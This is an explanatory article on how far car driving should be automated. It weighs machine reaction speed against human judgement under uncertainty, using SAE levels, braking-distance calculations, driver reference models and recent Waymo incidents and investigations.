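# Can Fully Automated Driving Be Trusted? Reaction Time, Uncertainty and the Degree of Automation

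## What is in dispute, and what do the terms mean?

Driving automation means using sensors and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. It ranges from cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front to a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat. The dispute is about how much of the driving to automate. One side holds that people react too slowly and pay too little attention to drive, or even to serve as a backup, so machines should do all the driving. The other side holds that machines fail in conditions their designers did not foresee, so people should keep a larger part of the driving wherever the situation is unclear or a mistake would be serious.

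A car steering itself along a freeway at 65 miles an hour may come upon a dark object that its software cannot identify, two seconds (about 58 metres) ahead in its lane. The object could be an empty bag or a steel plate. Braking hard for a bag risks a rear-end collision, while driving over a steel plate may wreck the car. Should the software decide what the car does, or should the person in the driver's seat, or someone in an office looking through the car's cameras?

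SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard most of the field's vocabulary comes from, describes a slower version of this case. A driverless vehicle detects an object that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A remote worker sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to go on. This works when the vehicle can safely stop and wait. With two seconds left at freeway speed, a remote worker can't help, and a passenger reading a book probably can't either.

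Automated cars can also fail when they have time to react but do not recognise what is ahead. On 5 November 2026 three driverless taxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, in The Straits Times, reports that the next day another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November by barring driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state. Waymo says the Route 101 encounters caused no injuries or collisions. In CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger in a similar incident in May says there were construction signs, lights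 and police in the distance, and the car sped up. The passenger had time to see the signs, but the car did not recognise them. In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

### Who must watch and who must act

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how much of the driving task the system performs, who must watch the road meanwhile, and who must act when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operating domain (the conditions it is designed for). The driving task consists of steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

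The operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which engineers designed the system. Waymo's Los Angeles service covers only part of the county and still excludes the airport, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). A regulator may also permit a narrower domain than the engineers designed for, as the DMV now does on freeways.

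| SAE level | What the machine does | Who watches the road | Who acts at a failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings and momentary help at most | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steering and speed | Driver, throughout | Driver, immediately |
| 3 (conditional automation) | All driving within its operating domain | Machine | Driver, after a request or an evident fault |
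| 4 (full automation within set conditions) | All driving within its operating domain | Machine | Machine |
| 5 (full automation everywhere) | All driving that a person could manage | Machine | Machine |

At Level 2 the driver must monitor both the road and the system. At Level 3 the person need only be "receptive", which SAE International compares to hearing and responding to a fire alarm without having been watching it. The Level 3 system must detect its own limits, issue a takeover request (the signal that the driver must resume control) and keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. Researchers have run experiments with drivers to test whether several seconds are enough.

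At Level 4, nobody in the car has to respond. If a component fails, the system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, on the shoulder where possible. Some Level 3 systems can do the same when the shoulder is clear, but Level 4 differs from Level 3 in guaranteeing it in every case. The 2021 standard also lets the designers of a Level 4 car prevent passengers from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash.

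SAE formerly called Level 4 "high" automation and only Level 5 "full", names from which a buyer could learn little about the person's duty. The current edition, SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), states that duty in its short descriptions. It describes Level 2 with the words "continual driver supervision necessary" and Level 4 as automated driving "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". Neither Level 4 nor Level 5 needs a driver, so the argument over full automation concerns both, and in practice mostly Level 4.

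Partial automation is already common in late 2026. China's industry ministry puts the penetration of Level 2 systems in the country's passenger vehicles at 70.5 percent, according to Global Times in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. The ministry has also issued a binding safety standard for conditional automation and Level 4, which takes effect in July 2027. Driverless cars are in daily commercial use in the United States. Waymo operates in 15 cities according to the Los Angeles Times, although *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports 13 operating areas. Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News in *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Its rivals Motional, Tesla and Zoox are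 also expanding. Waymo's cars used freeways in five areas (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin) until the company suspended all freeway service after the California order.

### What the levels leave out

Even an article in SAE International's own magazine, *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021), calls the classification "perpetually controversial". One complaint relevant here is that a single scale from all-human to all-machine hides how driver and car have to work together. Canellas and Haga (2020) argue this in *Unsafe At Any Level*, using the death of Walter Huang, an engineer whose Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018. Tesla responded that Huang knew its Autopilot system was imperfect and could only have crashed by not paying attention.

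Canellas and Haga reply that Level 2 makes such inattention foreseeable. Designers automate whatever the technology allows and leave the rest to the driver, a practice known as leftover allocation. The driver then mostly watches for rare failures, and engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep that up for long. The driver must also judge when the system should be on, without seeing much of how it works, and must take over the whole task at once when it fails. Canellas and Haga compare this to working in a two-person team in which only your partner has the instructions. You may have to finish the job without notice, and if the team fails, the fault is entirely yours.

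Some of the people who developed the idea of levels share these doubts. Thomas Sheridan devised the first scale of automation levels with William Verplank in 1978. He has since written that he never intended it as a prescription for design, and he gives the levels for cars as an example of a scale that does not suit its setting. John Lee, whom EE World Online quotes from a journal issue on the subject, thinks that looking at a vehicle from several perspectives may achieve more than refining the single question of "who does what".

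SAE answers part of this objection by describing its levels as a taxonomy and expressly not as a safety standard. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) records that the document grew over its first ten years to include the human roles. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) examined how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. They found a gap between what the taxonomy covers and what these groups understand and need, but also concluded that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to propose. The objection seems right about anyone who treats the levels as a design guide or a ranking of safety, but weaker against using them to say who must watch. Whether people can in fact keep watch is an empirical question that no classification could settle.

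Another limit of the levels matters more for an argument about reaction time. They count only sustained driving, so SAE International leaves out automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. A car can therefore still be Level 0 even if it detects a danger, chooses to brake and does so on its own before the driver reacts.

The degree of automation is how much of the perceiving, deciding and acting the machine does without a person. It can be high for one function and low for another in the same car. In supervisory control, the machine does the work while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Level 2 driving is a common example. At Level 3, the person no longer monitors the machine but waits for a signal to take over.

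The right degree of automation depends on several factors that people in the dispute often conflate. The time budget is the time between a warning or fault and the moment when action comes too late. For the object on the freeway, it is less than two seconds, because the car must start braking before it reaches the object. Uncertainty is the extent to which the available information fails to determine the state of the situation or the right response to it. Criticality is how severe the consequences of a wrong or missing action would be. A bag and a steel plate differ greatly in criticality, so a driver or system that cannot tell which one lies ahead also cannot tell how critical the situation is.

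These quantities vary independently. When a child runs out from behind a parked car, there is hardly any time to react, but little doubt about what to do. At the closed freeway in California, the time budget was probably much longer. The problem was uncertainty, and criticality was high because people were working on the road.

Trust, meaning what people feel towards a car, also differs from trustworthiness, which depends on how the car performs. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, uses "calibrated trust" in *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?* to mean that a driver's confidence matches what the vehicle can do. It warns that too much trust leads to hazardous use, while too little leads drivers to leave the system off and lose whatever safety it offers. A crash in China's Jiangxi Province in October 2025 shows the danger of too much trust. City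 News Service reports in *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* that a driver using an assistance system had been driving with hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds when the car ran into a broken-down semi-trailer that it had failed to detect. The crash killed a family of three, and investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes.

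A car's trustworthiness depends on how safely it drives, which a survey of drivers' confidence cannot measure. China's new standard, for example, requires Level 3 and Level 4 systems to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver.

### Three positions

Supporters of fully automated driving argue that people are unreliable drivers. People take time to notice a hazard and brake, they get tired and look at their phones, and they are even worse at supervising a machine that drives. On this view, a human backup is the least dependable part of the system at the worst moment. When the machine makes a mistake, supporters would improve the machine, since one software fix can reach a whole fleet. The companies come closest to holding this position publicly. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all claim their technology is safer than human drivers. Whether that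 is true depends on crash rates, and the claim concerns only their own cars and does not show that all driving should be automated.

Mary (Missy) Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, is the best-known holder of the view that people should stay more involved when uncertainty and stakes are higher. She is concerned with situations that call for knowledge-based reasoning, which means working out a response from general understanding when no learned rule fits. In a 2018 commentary quoted by EE World Online, she wrote that cars will be only partly capable and "potentially very dangerous" until they can handle uncertainty in these situations at least as well as people do. She wrote this before driverless taxis carried passengers in large numbers, but the events in California fit her argument. The DMV says that the November incidents happened despite corrective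 actions after those in May, and Waymo now continues its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The difficulty with her position is that a person needs time before they can help, and an uncertain situation may not allow any.

A third view is that the available time should determine whether the machine or a person decides. If a person could not act soon enough, the machine acts, however unclear the situation; if there are minutes to spare, a person can decide. Nuclear plants follow a rule of this kind, leaving the first response to a serious fault to automatic systems. SAE takes no position on how much to automate, but its Level 3 also depends on the available time, since the takeover request must come early enough for the driver to respond. However, the available time does not determine whether the machine should brake, swerve or carry on, and a machine that has to act within two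 seconds may still act wrongly. Designers also partly control how much time is available, because they can make a car slow down when its software cannot classify what lies ahead.

Full automation and the time rule both leave the dark object on the freeway to the machine, because only the machine can act soon enough. They differ on the construction closure, where a car might have slowed at the first signs, pulled over and waited for a person to say which way was open.

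## How much safety does a faster reaction buy?

Machines respond to hazards faster than people do, and supporters of full automation make this one of their main arguments. A car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres every second, so each tenth of a second of delay in braking adds almost 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. Whether that extra distance matters depends on the car's speed when the hazard appears, which a driver can often change beforehand.

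### How long people take to brake

Response time runs from the moment a hazard becomes visible to the first braking or steering. In that time the driver has to notice the hazard, recognize it as a danger, decide to brake, and move a foot from the accelerator to the brake pedal. The foot movement takes only two or three tenths of a second. Most of the variation comes from noticing and interpreting, which depend on how much the driver expected the hazard.

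Marc Green reviewed decades of braking experiments in *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000). Drivers who know a signal is coming typically take 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to brake. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to an unexpected but ordinary signal, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and about 1.5 seconds when something suddenly enters their path. These figures are for people with their eyes on the road. Someone reading a message must first look up, and someone taking back control from an automated car usually needs longer still. American highway engineers allow 2.5 seconds when they calculate how far ahead a driver must be able to see, so that slower drivers can stop too.

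Reaction time is often hard to measure on a real road because it is unclear when the hazard began. In a laboratory, an experimenter can start a stopwatch when switching on a red light. But suppose a car in the next lane drifts towards the line, touches it and then crosses. A driver who brakes as it crosses has reacted instantly if the hazard began at the crossing, but slowly if it began with the drift. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes this as the lack of a clear event to "start the clock".

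In 2022, Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed measuring response time from the moment the evidence begins to contradict what a driver expects of other road users. Surprising evidence then builds up until the driver responds, so the same person has shorter response times to sudden events than to gradual ones. This fits real traffic better than a fixed number of seconds, but it means that every measured response time depends on an assumption about what the driver should have expected. If a driver passing a school already expects children to run out, the measurement may start well before any child appears.

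Automated systems can do the same work faster. *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin et al., 2018) sets a target of 100 milliseconds for turning sensor data into a driving decision, which would be faster than the quickest human reaction. That target covers only the computing. The software may also need several camera images to be sure that an object is real, and the brakes need time to build pressure, as they do when a person brakes. Half a second is a plausible working figure for the total delay when the hazard is clear.

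There may be no useful reaction-time figure for an unclear hazard. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 detected her more than five seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her.

### Distance, speed and anticipation

The distance a car needs to stop has two parts:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the response time and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The table applies the formula to an obstacle 25 metres ahead, with the car braking at 7 m/s², as in a hard stop on a dry road.

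| Speed | Response time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 13.8 m | Stops with 4.3 m to spare |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 20.8 m | 13.8 m | Hits at about 42 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 1.5 s | 12.5 m | 5.0 m | Stops with 7.5 m to spare |

In the second row, the car has only 4.2 metres left when the brakes come on, so it loses 8 km/h before the impact. This is the best argument for automated driving, and a strong one, because one second of delay makes the difference between a stop and a collision that could easily kill a pedestrian.

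The third row shows that a driver who reacts more slowly than the machine can still do better by slowing down beforehand. At a lower speed, the car covers less ground before the driver responds and needs far less distance to brake, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. With 25 metres available, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond can stop from up to 39 km/h, and a machine that takes half a second can stop from up to 56 km/h. Responding one second sooner therefore raises the highest speed from which the car can stop by about 17 km/h, and a driver who sees a reason to slow down by that much in advance can stop in the same distance.

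Anticipation also shortens reaction time. If Green's figures hold, a driver travelling at 50 km/h who expects the obstacle brakes after 0.75 seconds instead of 1.5 and stops just under a metre short of it.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, similarly points out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records. The comparison is loose, since young drivers also differ in experience, how much risk they accept and when they drive. Still, if reflexes decided most crashes, young drivers should have the better records.

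Machines can anticipate hazards too. A programmer can make a car slow down beside parked vehicles, and that car then has both anticipation and a faster reaction. People can't anticipate every hazard, and when there is no warning, a faster reaction is clearly better. For example, a deer can suddenly jump out of a dark wood, and few drivers would accept driving at 30 km/h on every country road because of that risk.

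Even a faster reaction may not prevent a collision. The dark object in the previous section lay 58 metres ahead of a car travelling at 65 miles an hour. Braking from that speed takes about 60 metres, so even a machine with no delay could not stop in time. With a half-second response the car would reach the object at about 34 mph, and with a 1.5-second response at about 57 mph. Reacting faster would greatly reduce the damage if the object is a steel plate, but it does not help distinguish a steel plate from a bag.

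### What emergency braking has achieved

Automatic emergency braking gives the clearest measure of how much a faster reaction helps, because a person does all the rest of the driving. *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017), by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without such equipment. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle in front 27 percent less often than comparable cars without a warning. The reduction was 50 percent for cars that also braked by themselves. The gap between the two figures is only a rough measure of how much safety improves when the car brakes instead of waiting for the driver, because different car models carried the two systems.

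In 2015, Brian Fildes and colleagues combined data from several countries and found 38 percent fewer rear-end crashes with systems that work only at low speed. The benefit is smaller for pedestrians: Cicchino reported in 2022 that emergency braking cut crashes with them by about 27 percent, with no detectable benefit on unlit roads at night. A computer reacts just as fast in the dark, so those cars' sensors probably did not detect people well enough there.

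Driverless cars also have fewer of the crashes that fast braking should prevent. *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (Streetsblog USA, 2026) describes an IIHS study which found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Quick braking and longer following distances probably both contribute to this, but the crash count cannot show how much each one does.

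These results support letting a machine brake in the last second before a crash, but they do not by themselves support removing the driver, since the cars that had about half as many rear-end crashes still had human drivers. Anyone who argues for full automation because of reaction time has to show how much safer it is than a human driver with good automatic emergency braking. Comparing it with a human driver who lacks that system overstates the gain.

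### Reference drivers

Engineers judge whether a machine did well in a particular crash by comparing it with a reference driver, a mathematical model of a person in the same situation. A computer replays the events with the model in control. The result depends heavily on what kind of driver the model represents.

Waymo's model is called NIEON, for "Non-Impaired, with Eyes always on the cONflict". It represents a sober, alert driver who never looks away, which is a higher standard than the average motorist. The model's timing is based on Engström's account of surprise, so it has no single response time. Analysts determine when the evidence of a conflict began and how quickly it grew, and the model's response time depends on both.

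John Scanlon and colleagues (2022), also at Waymo, tested both NIEON and Waymo's own software on reconstructions of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They put each in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5 percent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. Accounting for the lower speeds in the remaining collisions, the researchers estimated that NIEON cut the risk of serious injury by 84 percent and the software by 93 percent.

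Waymo presents this as a win over an ideal human, and on these figures it is one. But the attentive human model already achieved five-sixths of the software's result, so most of the improvement over the people in the real crashes came from being sober and watching the road. This still favours automation, since machines do not drink or text, but it is a different argument from faster reactions. The evidence is also limited, because Waymo built both the car and the human model it was compared with, and ran the simulations itself on a small number of crashes from a single suburban city.

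United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, requires automated lane keeping systems, a Level 3 function for motorways, to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research service, explains that the regulation uses two driver models to determine which crashes are preventable. The system must avoid those crashes.

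The first of the two, which *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls the Japanese model, is based on reaction time. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how it deals with a car that cuts in from the next lane:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres to either side of the centre of its lane without any response from the model.
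2. Once the other car goes beyond that, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. It brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away at the current speeds.
4. Its deceleration then reaches 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds and stays there.

The regulation gives no sources or reasons for these values, although the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background. In the earlier example of an obstacle 25 metres ahead at 50 km/h, a driver who behaved like this model would need about 33 metres to stop, so would hit the obstacle at about 39 km/h. The model was written for motorways and encounters with other cars, so the comparison shows only that its reactions are ordinary human ones.

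The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, continuously estimates how risky the situation is becoming and brakes in proportion, instead of using a fixed threshold for danger. It brakes gently at first (up to 4 m/s²) and harder (up to 6 m/s²) once a crash is imminent. This makes it more like a driver who eases off when the car alongside starts to drift.

Olleja and colleagues tested whether real drivers behave like either model. They used 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in abruptly, taken from an American project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on ordinary journeys. They removed the real driver's braking from each recording, let the car continue at constant speed, and had each model brake instead. The real drivers had avoided a collision every time, but the reaction-time model generally braked later than they did and crashed in three cases. The Fuzzy Safety Model generally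 braked much earlier than they did, and may react too strongly to small sideways movements. The researchers concluded that the reaction-time model was not really competent and careful, and that the Fuzzy Safety Model was too careful.

The three crashes are weaker evidence than they appear. The sample consisted of near-crashes, in which the human driver by definition avoided a collision, so any model that drives differently is likely to crash in a few of them. The researchers also left out drivers who were distracted or who steered away instead of braking. The difference in timing is harder to dismiss. If the first model is slower than ordinary attentive drivers, a carmaker can meet the standard with a system that is also slower than those drivers.

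It is less clear whether the second model is too careful. The drivers in these recordings had got into near-crashes, so a better driver might well have braked earlier. But that judgement is difficult to write into a regulation, because there is no recording of a perfectly careful driver.

In the journal version of their paper, Olleja and colleagues suggest that the models should take better account of urgency, which neither handles properly at present. A separate problem is that Regulation 157 reduces each test situation to a few numbers, such as speeds and gaps. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examines that simplification by running the regulation's driver models through situations recorded in real traffic and simplified versions of them.

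Koopman's objection applies to NIEON in particular and is more basic than any of these. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* he argues that such a model shows whether a car responded well once the danger was visible, but not whether it should already have been driving more cautiously. The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Better Than Whom?* treats his careful and competent driver as a stricter standard than Waymo's attentive one. Regulation 157 also uses the words "competent and careful", but the driver in its reaction-time model does not slow down until another car has left its usual place in the lane.

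### The Santa Monica collision

The difference between the two standards matters in a collision outside a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), on 3 March.

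At about 8:30 am, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger by the school turned left from a stop sign and drove north along 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth, went round the front of it and ran across the road. A large SUV ahead of that vehicle hid her until the last moment. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

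Waymo published its account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), five days after the collision. The company says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard and had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. It says this difference demonstrates the "material safety benefit" of its system.

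The post gives neither the model's response time nor when timing began, but the three speeds allow an estimate. If the car and the model driver both braked at a steady 7 m/s², the car began braking about 3.6 metres before the point of impact and the model driver about 1.3 metres before it. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3 metres between those points in about 0.3 seconds. This is the advantage Waymo claims over an attentive human, and it is much less than the full second in the earlier example. It still matters, because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

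If the girl had appeared at the same distance from a Waymo travelling at 15 mph, the car would have stopped before reaching her. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph takes as much road as braking from 15.9 mph to a stop (17² − 6² ≈ 15.9²). The model driver, which reacts more slowly, would have stopped in time from about 12 mph. These results are approximate because the published speeds are rounded and the girl was moving, but they suggest that driving 2 mph slower would have helped her more than the machine's quicker reaction did.

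The NTSB places the collision in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. The NTSB has not found this, and the inference is uncertain because the car had recently turned from a stop sign and gentle acceleration after the 15 mph zone ended would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph. The preliminary account does not give the car's speed at the zone boundary, which would settle the question.

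Koopman's objection applies even if the car kept to the speed limit. It was drop-off time, vehicles were stopped in the road, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby. He considers it normal for a child to step out between cars in such a place, and says a careful driver would have slowed down in advance or taken another route. Cummings, who favours keeping people more involved when the stakes are high, told Axios that Waymo should release its video to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

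William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, defends the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He says that Waymos keep to the speed limit, while many people in school zones do not, and that a faster car would have hurt the child much more. The arithmetic supports him, since a driver with the model's response time, travelling at the legal 25 mph, would have barely braked before reaching her.

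Riggs and Koopman can both be right, because Riggs compares the car with the drivers on the road and Koopman compares it with the driver one would want outside a school. The ordinary driver is the relevant comparison for deciding whether robotaxis make streets safer overall, but whether this car was driven well enough should be judged against a careful driver, since a court would not excuse a human driver just because others drive worse. On the information published so far, the Waymo braked very well but was probably going a little too fast for the situation.

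The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, is examining the same issue in a preliminary evaluation it opened on 28 January, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was close to the school at drop-off time and had young pedestrians around it. It is also looking at how the system is meant to behave near schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

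Neither agency has published a conclusion. The NTSB was still investigating in September 2026 and had not determined a probable cause. On 9 November NHTSA opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Reuters report on that query, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the January evaluation but gives no outcome for it.

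The November query concerns cars that slowed or stopped in time for a school bus with flashing red lights, but then drove past it when they should have kept waiting. Waymo recalled its fleet over this in December 2025, but NHTSA says most of the incidents happened after the company had finished the software fix. Waymo replies that it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March.

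## Why would uncertainty be a reason to keep people involved?

The Waymos' mistake with the school buses was to set off again too soon, which quicker braking could not have prevented. Mary Cummings bases her case for keeping people involved on mistakes of judgement like this one. She came to the subject as a US Navy pilot. In the three years she flew F-18s, in which a computer translates the pilot's stick movements, one person a month died on average. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she attributes all of those deaths to problems between people and machines.

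In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) makes the argument most fully. She objects to engineers' common habit of automating as much as possible and treating the person as a disturbance in the system. She says they should instead ask what kind of thinking a task needs and how uncertain the situation is.

### From Fitts's list to a scale of uncertainty

Her starting point is a list from 1951. The psychologist Paul Fitts and a committee of the US National Research Council were preparing for a national air traffic control system, and they compared what people and machines do well. Cummings reproduces the comparison in roughly this form:

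| Attribute | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Comparatively slow |
| Power | Strong and steady | Comparatively weak |
| Consistency | Suited to repetition | Unreliable, because they learn and tire |
| Information capacity | Many channels at once | Mainly one channel |
| Memory | Exact storage | Better for principles and strategies |
| Reasoning | Deductive, fast, poor at correcting errors | Inductive, slow, good at correcting errors |
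| Sensing | Good at measuring, poor at recognising patterns | Wide range, with judgement |
| Perceiving | Copes badly with variation and noise | Copes better |

This is a later rewording. The 1951 list had eleven entries, and it compared people with "present-day machines", so Fitts did not claim that the division would last. In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised a different objection. They argued that such lists lead engineers to look for places where a machine can replace a person, although each replacement also changes the work that remains for people.

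Cummings replaces the list with a 1983 taxonomy by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, which distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that corrects the difference between the actual state and the intended one, as when a pilot holds a steady height. Rule-based behaviour is recognising a situation and following the matching procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour covers situations where no procedure fits, including those in Cummings's 2018 warning about self-driving cars.

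She adds a fourth kind, expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown just as long without any. In her diagram, uncertainty increases from skills at the bottom to expertise at the top, and the advantage shifts gradually from computers to people. The table gives her recommendation for each kind of behaviour. She discusses parking, but the other driving examples apply her categories to cases she does not discuss.

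| Behaviour | In flying | In driving | Recommended automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding height, heading and speed | Keeping in lane, parking | Best candidate, if sensors and feedback are reliable |
| Rule | Consulting the manual when an engine light comes on | Giving way at a junction | Possible, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Choosing where to land without engines | Getting past a closure with contradictory signs | Partial: the machine organises and filters information |
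| Expertise | Handling a failure unlike any before | Driving through an unfamiliar emergency scene | A person reasons, with the machine as a teammate |

Cummings therefore agrees with supporters of full automation about much of driving. She says machines arguably should take over its routine movements, because people tire, lose concentration after 20 to 30 minutes, and have a neuromuscular lag of about half a second. (She gives no source for the half second, but it is compatible with the 0.7 seconds a driver expecting a signal takes to brake.) Her example of reliable automation is the driverless mining truck, which repeats its route so exactly that programmers have to add variation to keep it from wearing ruts in the ground.

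Her example of a task that only looks simple is following a traffic officer's gestures. People do this with little effort, but in 2014 computer vision was not good enough for a car to do it. A task that is routine for people could therefore still be a poor candidate for automation.

Cummings's example of knowledge-based behaviour is the landing of US Airways Flight 1549 on the Hudson River in January 2009. Birds had disabled both engines, and the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, had to choose between a nearby airport and the river. The aircraft's computers helped keep it stable as it glided down, and she treats the landing as the work of a person and a machine together.

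### Four claims in one argument

Cummings does not set out her argument as a series of premises, but it depends on four claims:

1. The situations that most need judgement are also the most uncertain.
2. Machines get worse faster than people do as uncertainty rises.
3. In such situations, a person and a machine together do better than either alone.
4. The person can supply the judgement before it is too late.

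Judgement matters most under uncertainty, almost by definition, since knowledge-based reasoning begins where clear rules end. But uncertainty also depends on the observer. The officer's gestures were uncertain only for the machine. The passenger who rode towards a freeway closure in May saw signs, lights and police, and had little doubt about what they meant. But neither a person nor the software may be able to identify the dark object on the freeway.

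A person can help with the gestures and the closure because they have information or understanding that the machine lacks. A person can only guess about the dark object, as the machine does, and will guess later. So uncertainty is a reason to involve people only if they can reduce it.

### How machines and people cope with the unfamiliar

In 2014 it was easy to argue that machines coped much worse than people with unfamiliar things. Cummings cites an algorithm that learned from unlabelled images, but she misreads its result when she says it recognised cats with only 15.8 percent accuracy. Quoc Le and colleagues reported that figure for sorting images into more than 20,000 categories, where guessing almost never succeeds. Machine vision has also improved greatly since then. In 2019 Waymo showed one of its cars following a police officer's gestures at a junction where the traffic lights had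 failed.

Cummings has since moved her argument from vision in general to rare situations. In an interview with The Deep View in late 2024, her example was a man juggling in the middle of a San Francisco intersection. She calls him a known unknown, because engineers know that jugglers exist and can add pictures of them to the training data. If the balls flash, he becomes an unknown unknown. Rotating and flashing lights, such as those on police cars and fire engines, confuse computer vision in ways that she says nobody knows how to prevent.

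Similar failures were still happening in 2026. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Amazon's Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July because they failed to identify smoke, after one had driven into an active emergency. Waymo had recalled its cars a few months earlier because several had entered flooded streets. After a Waymo got stuck in Austin, Philip Koopman, who also objected to Waymo's model driver, said in Axios' *Future of Mobility* that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through" new and uncertain situations, where machine learning is at its worst.

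These cases show that machines fail in unfamiliar conditions, but not that they fail more often than people would. People drive into floodwater too. Cummings's paper also describes a human failure, the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of an aircraft that could still fly. She explains that they lacked the relevant knowledge and expertise. If she is right, experts have the advantage under uncertainty, not people in general, and most drivers have never practised for a rare emergency.

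She also reports newer tests in Physics Today. Her team drove cars towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph about 200 times, and found that one driver-assistance system now on sale could not reliably detect a pedestrian. This is a good reason to distrust that system, but it is weak evidence about driverless cars, which usually have more sensors and different software.

Waymo answers critics mainly with its crash record. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), the company claims 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, over 271 million miles. In 2024 Cummings said a fair comparison would need about 250 million miles of commercial service, which Waymo has now passed. But experts in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) caution that the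 current data reflect limited operating conditions.

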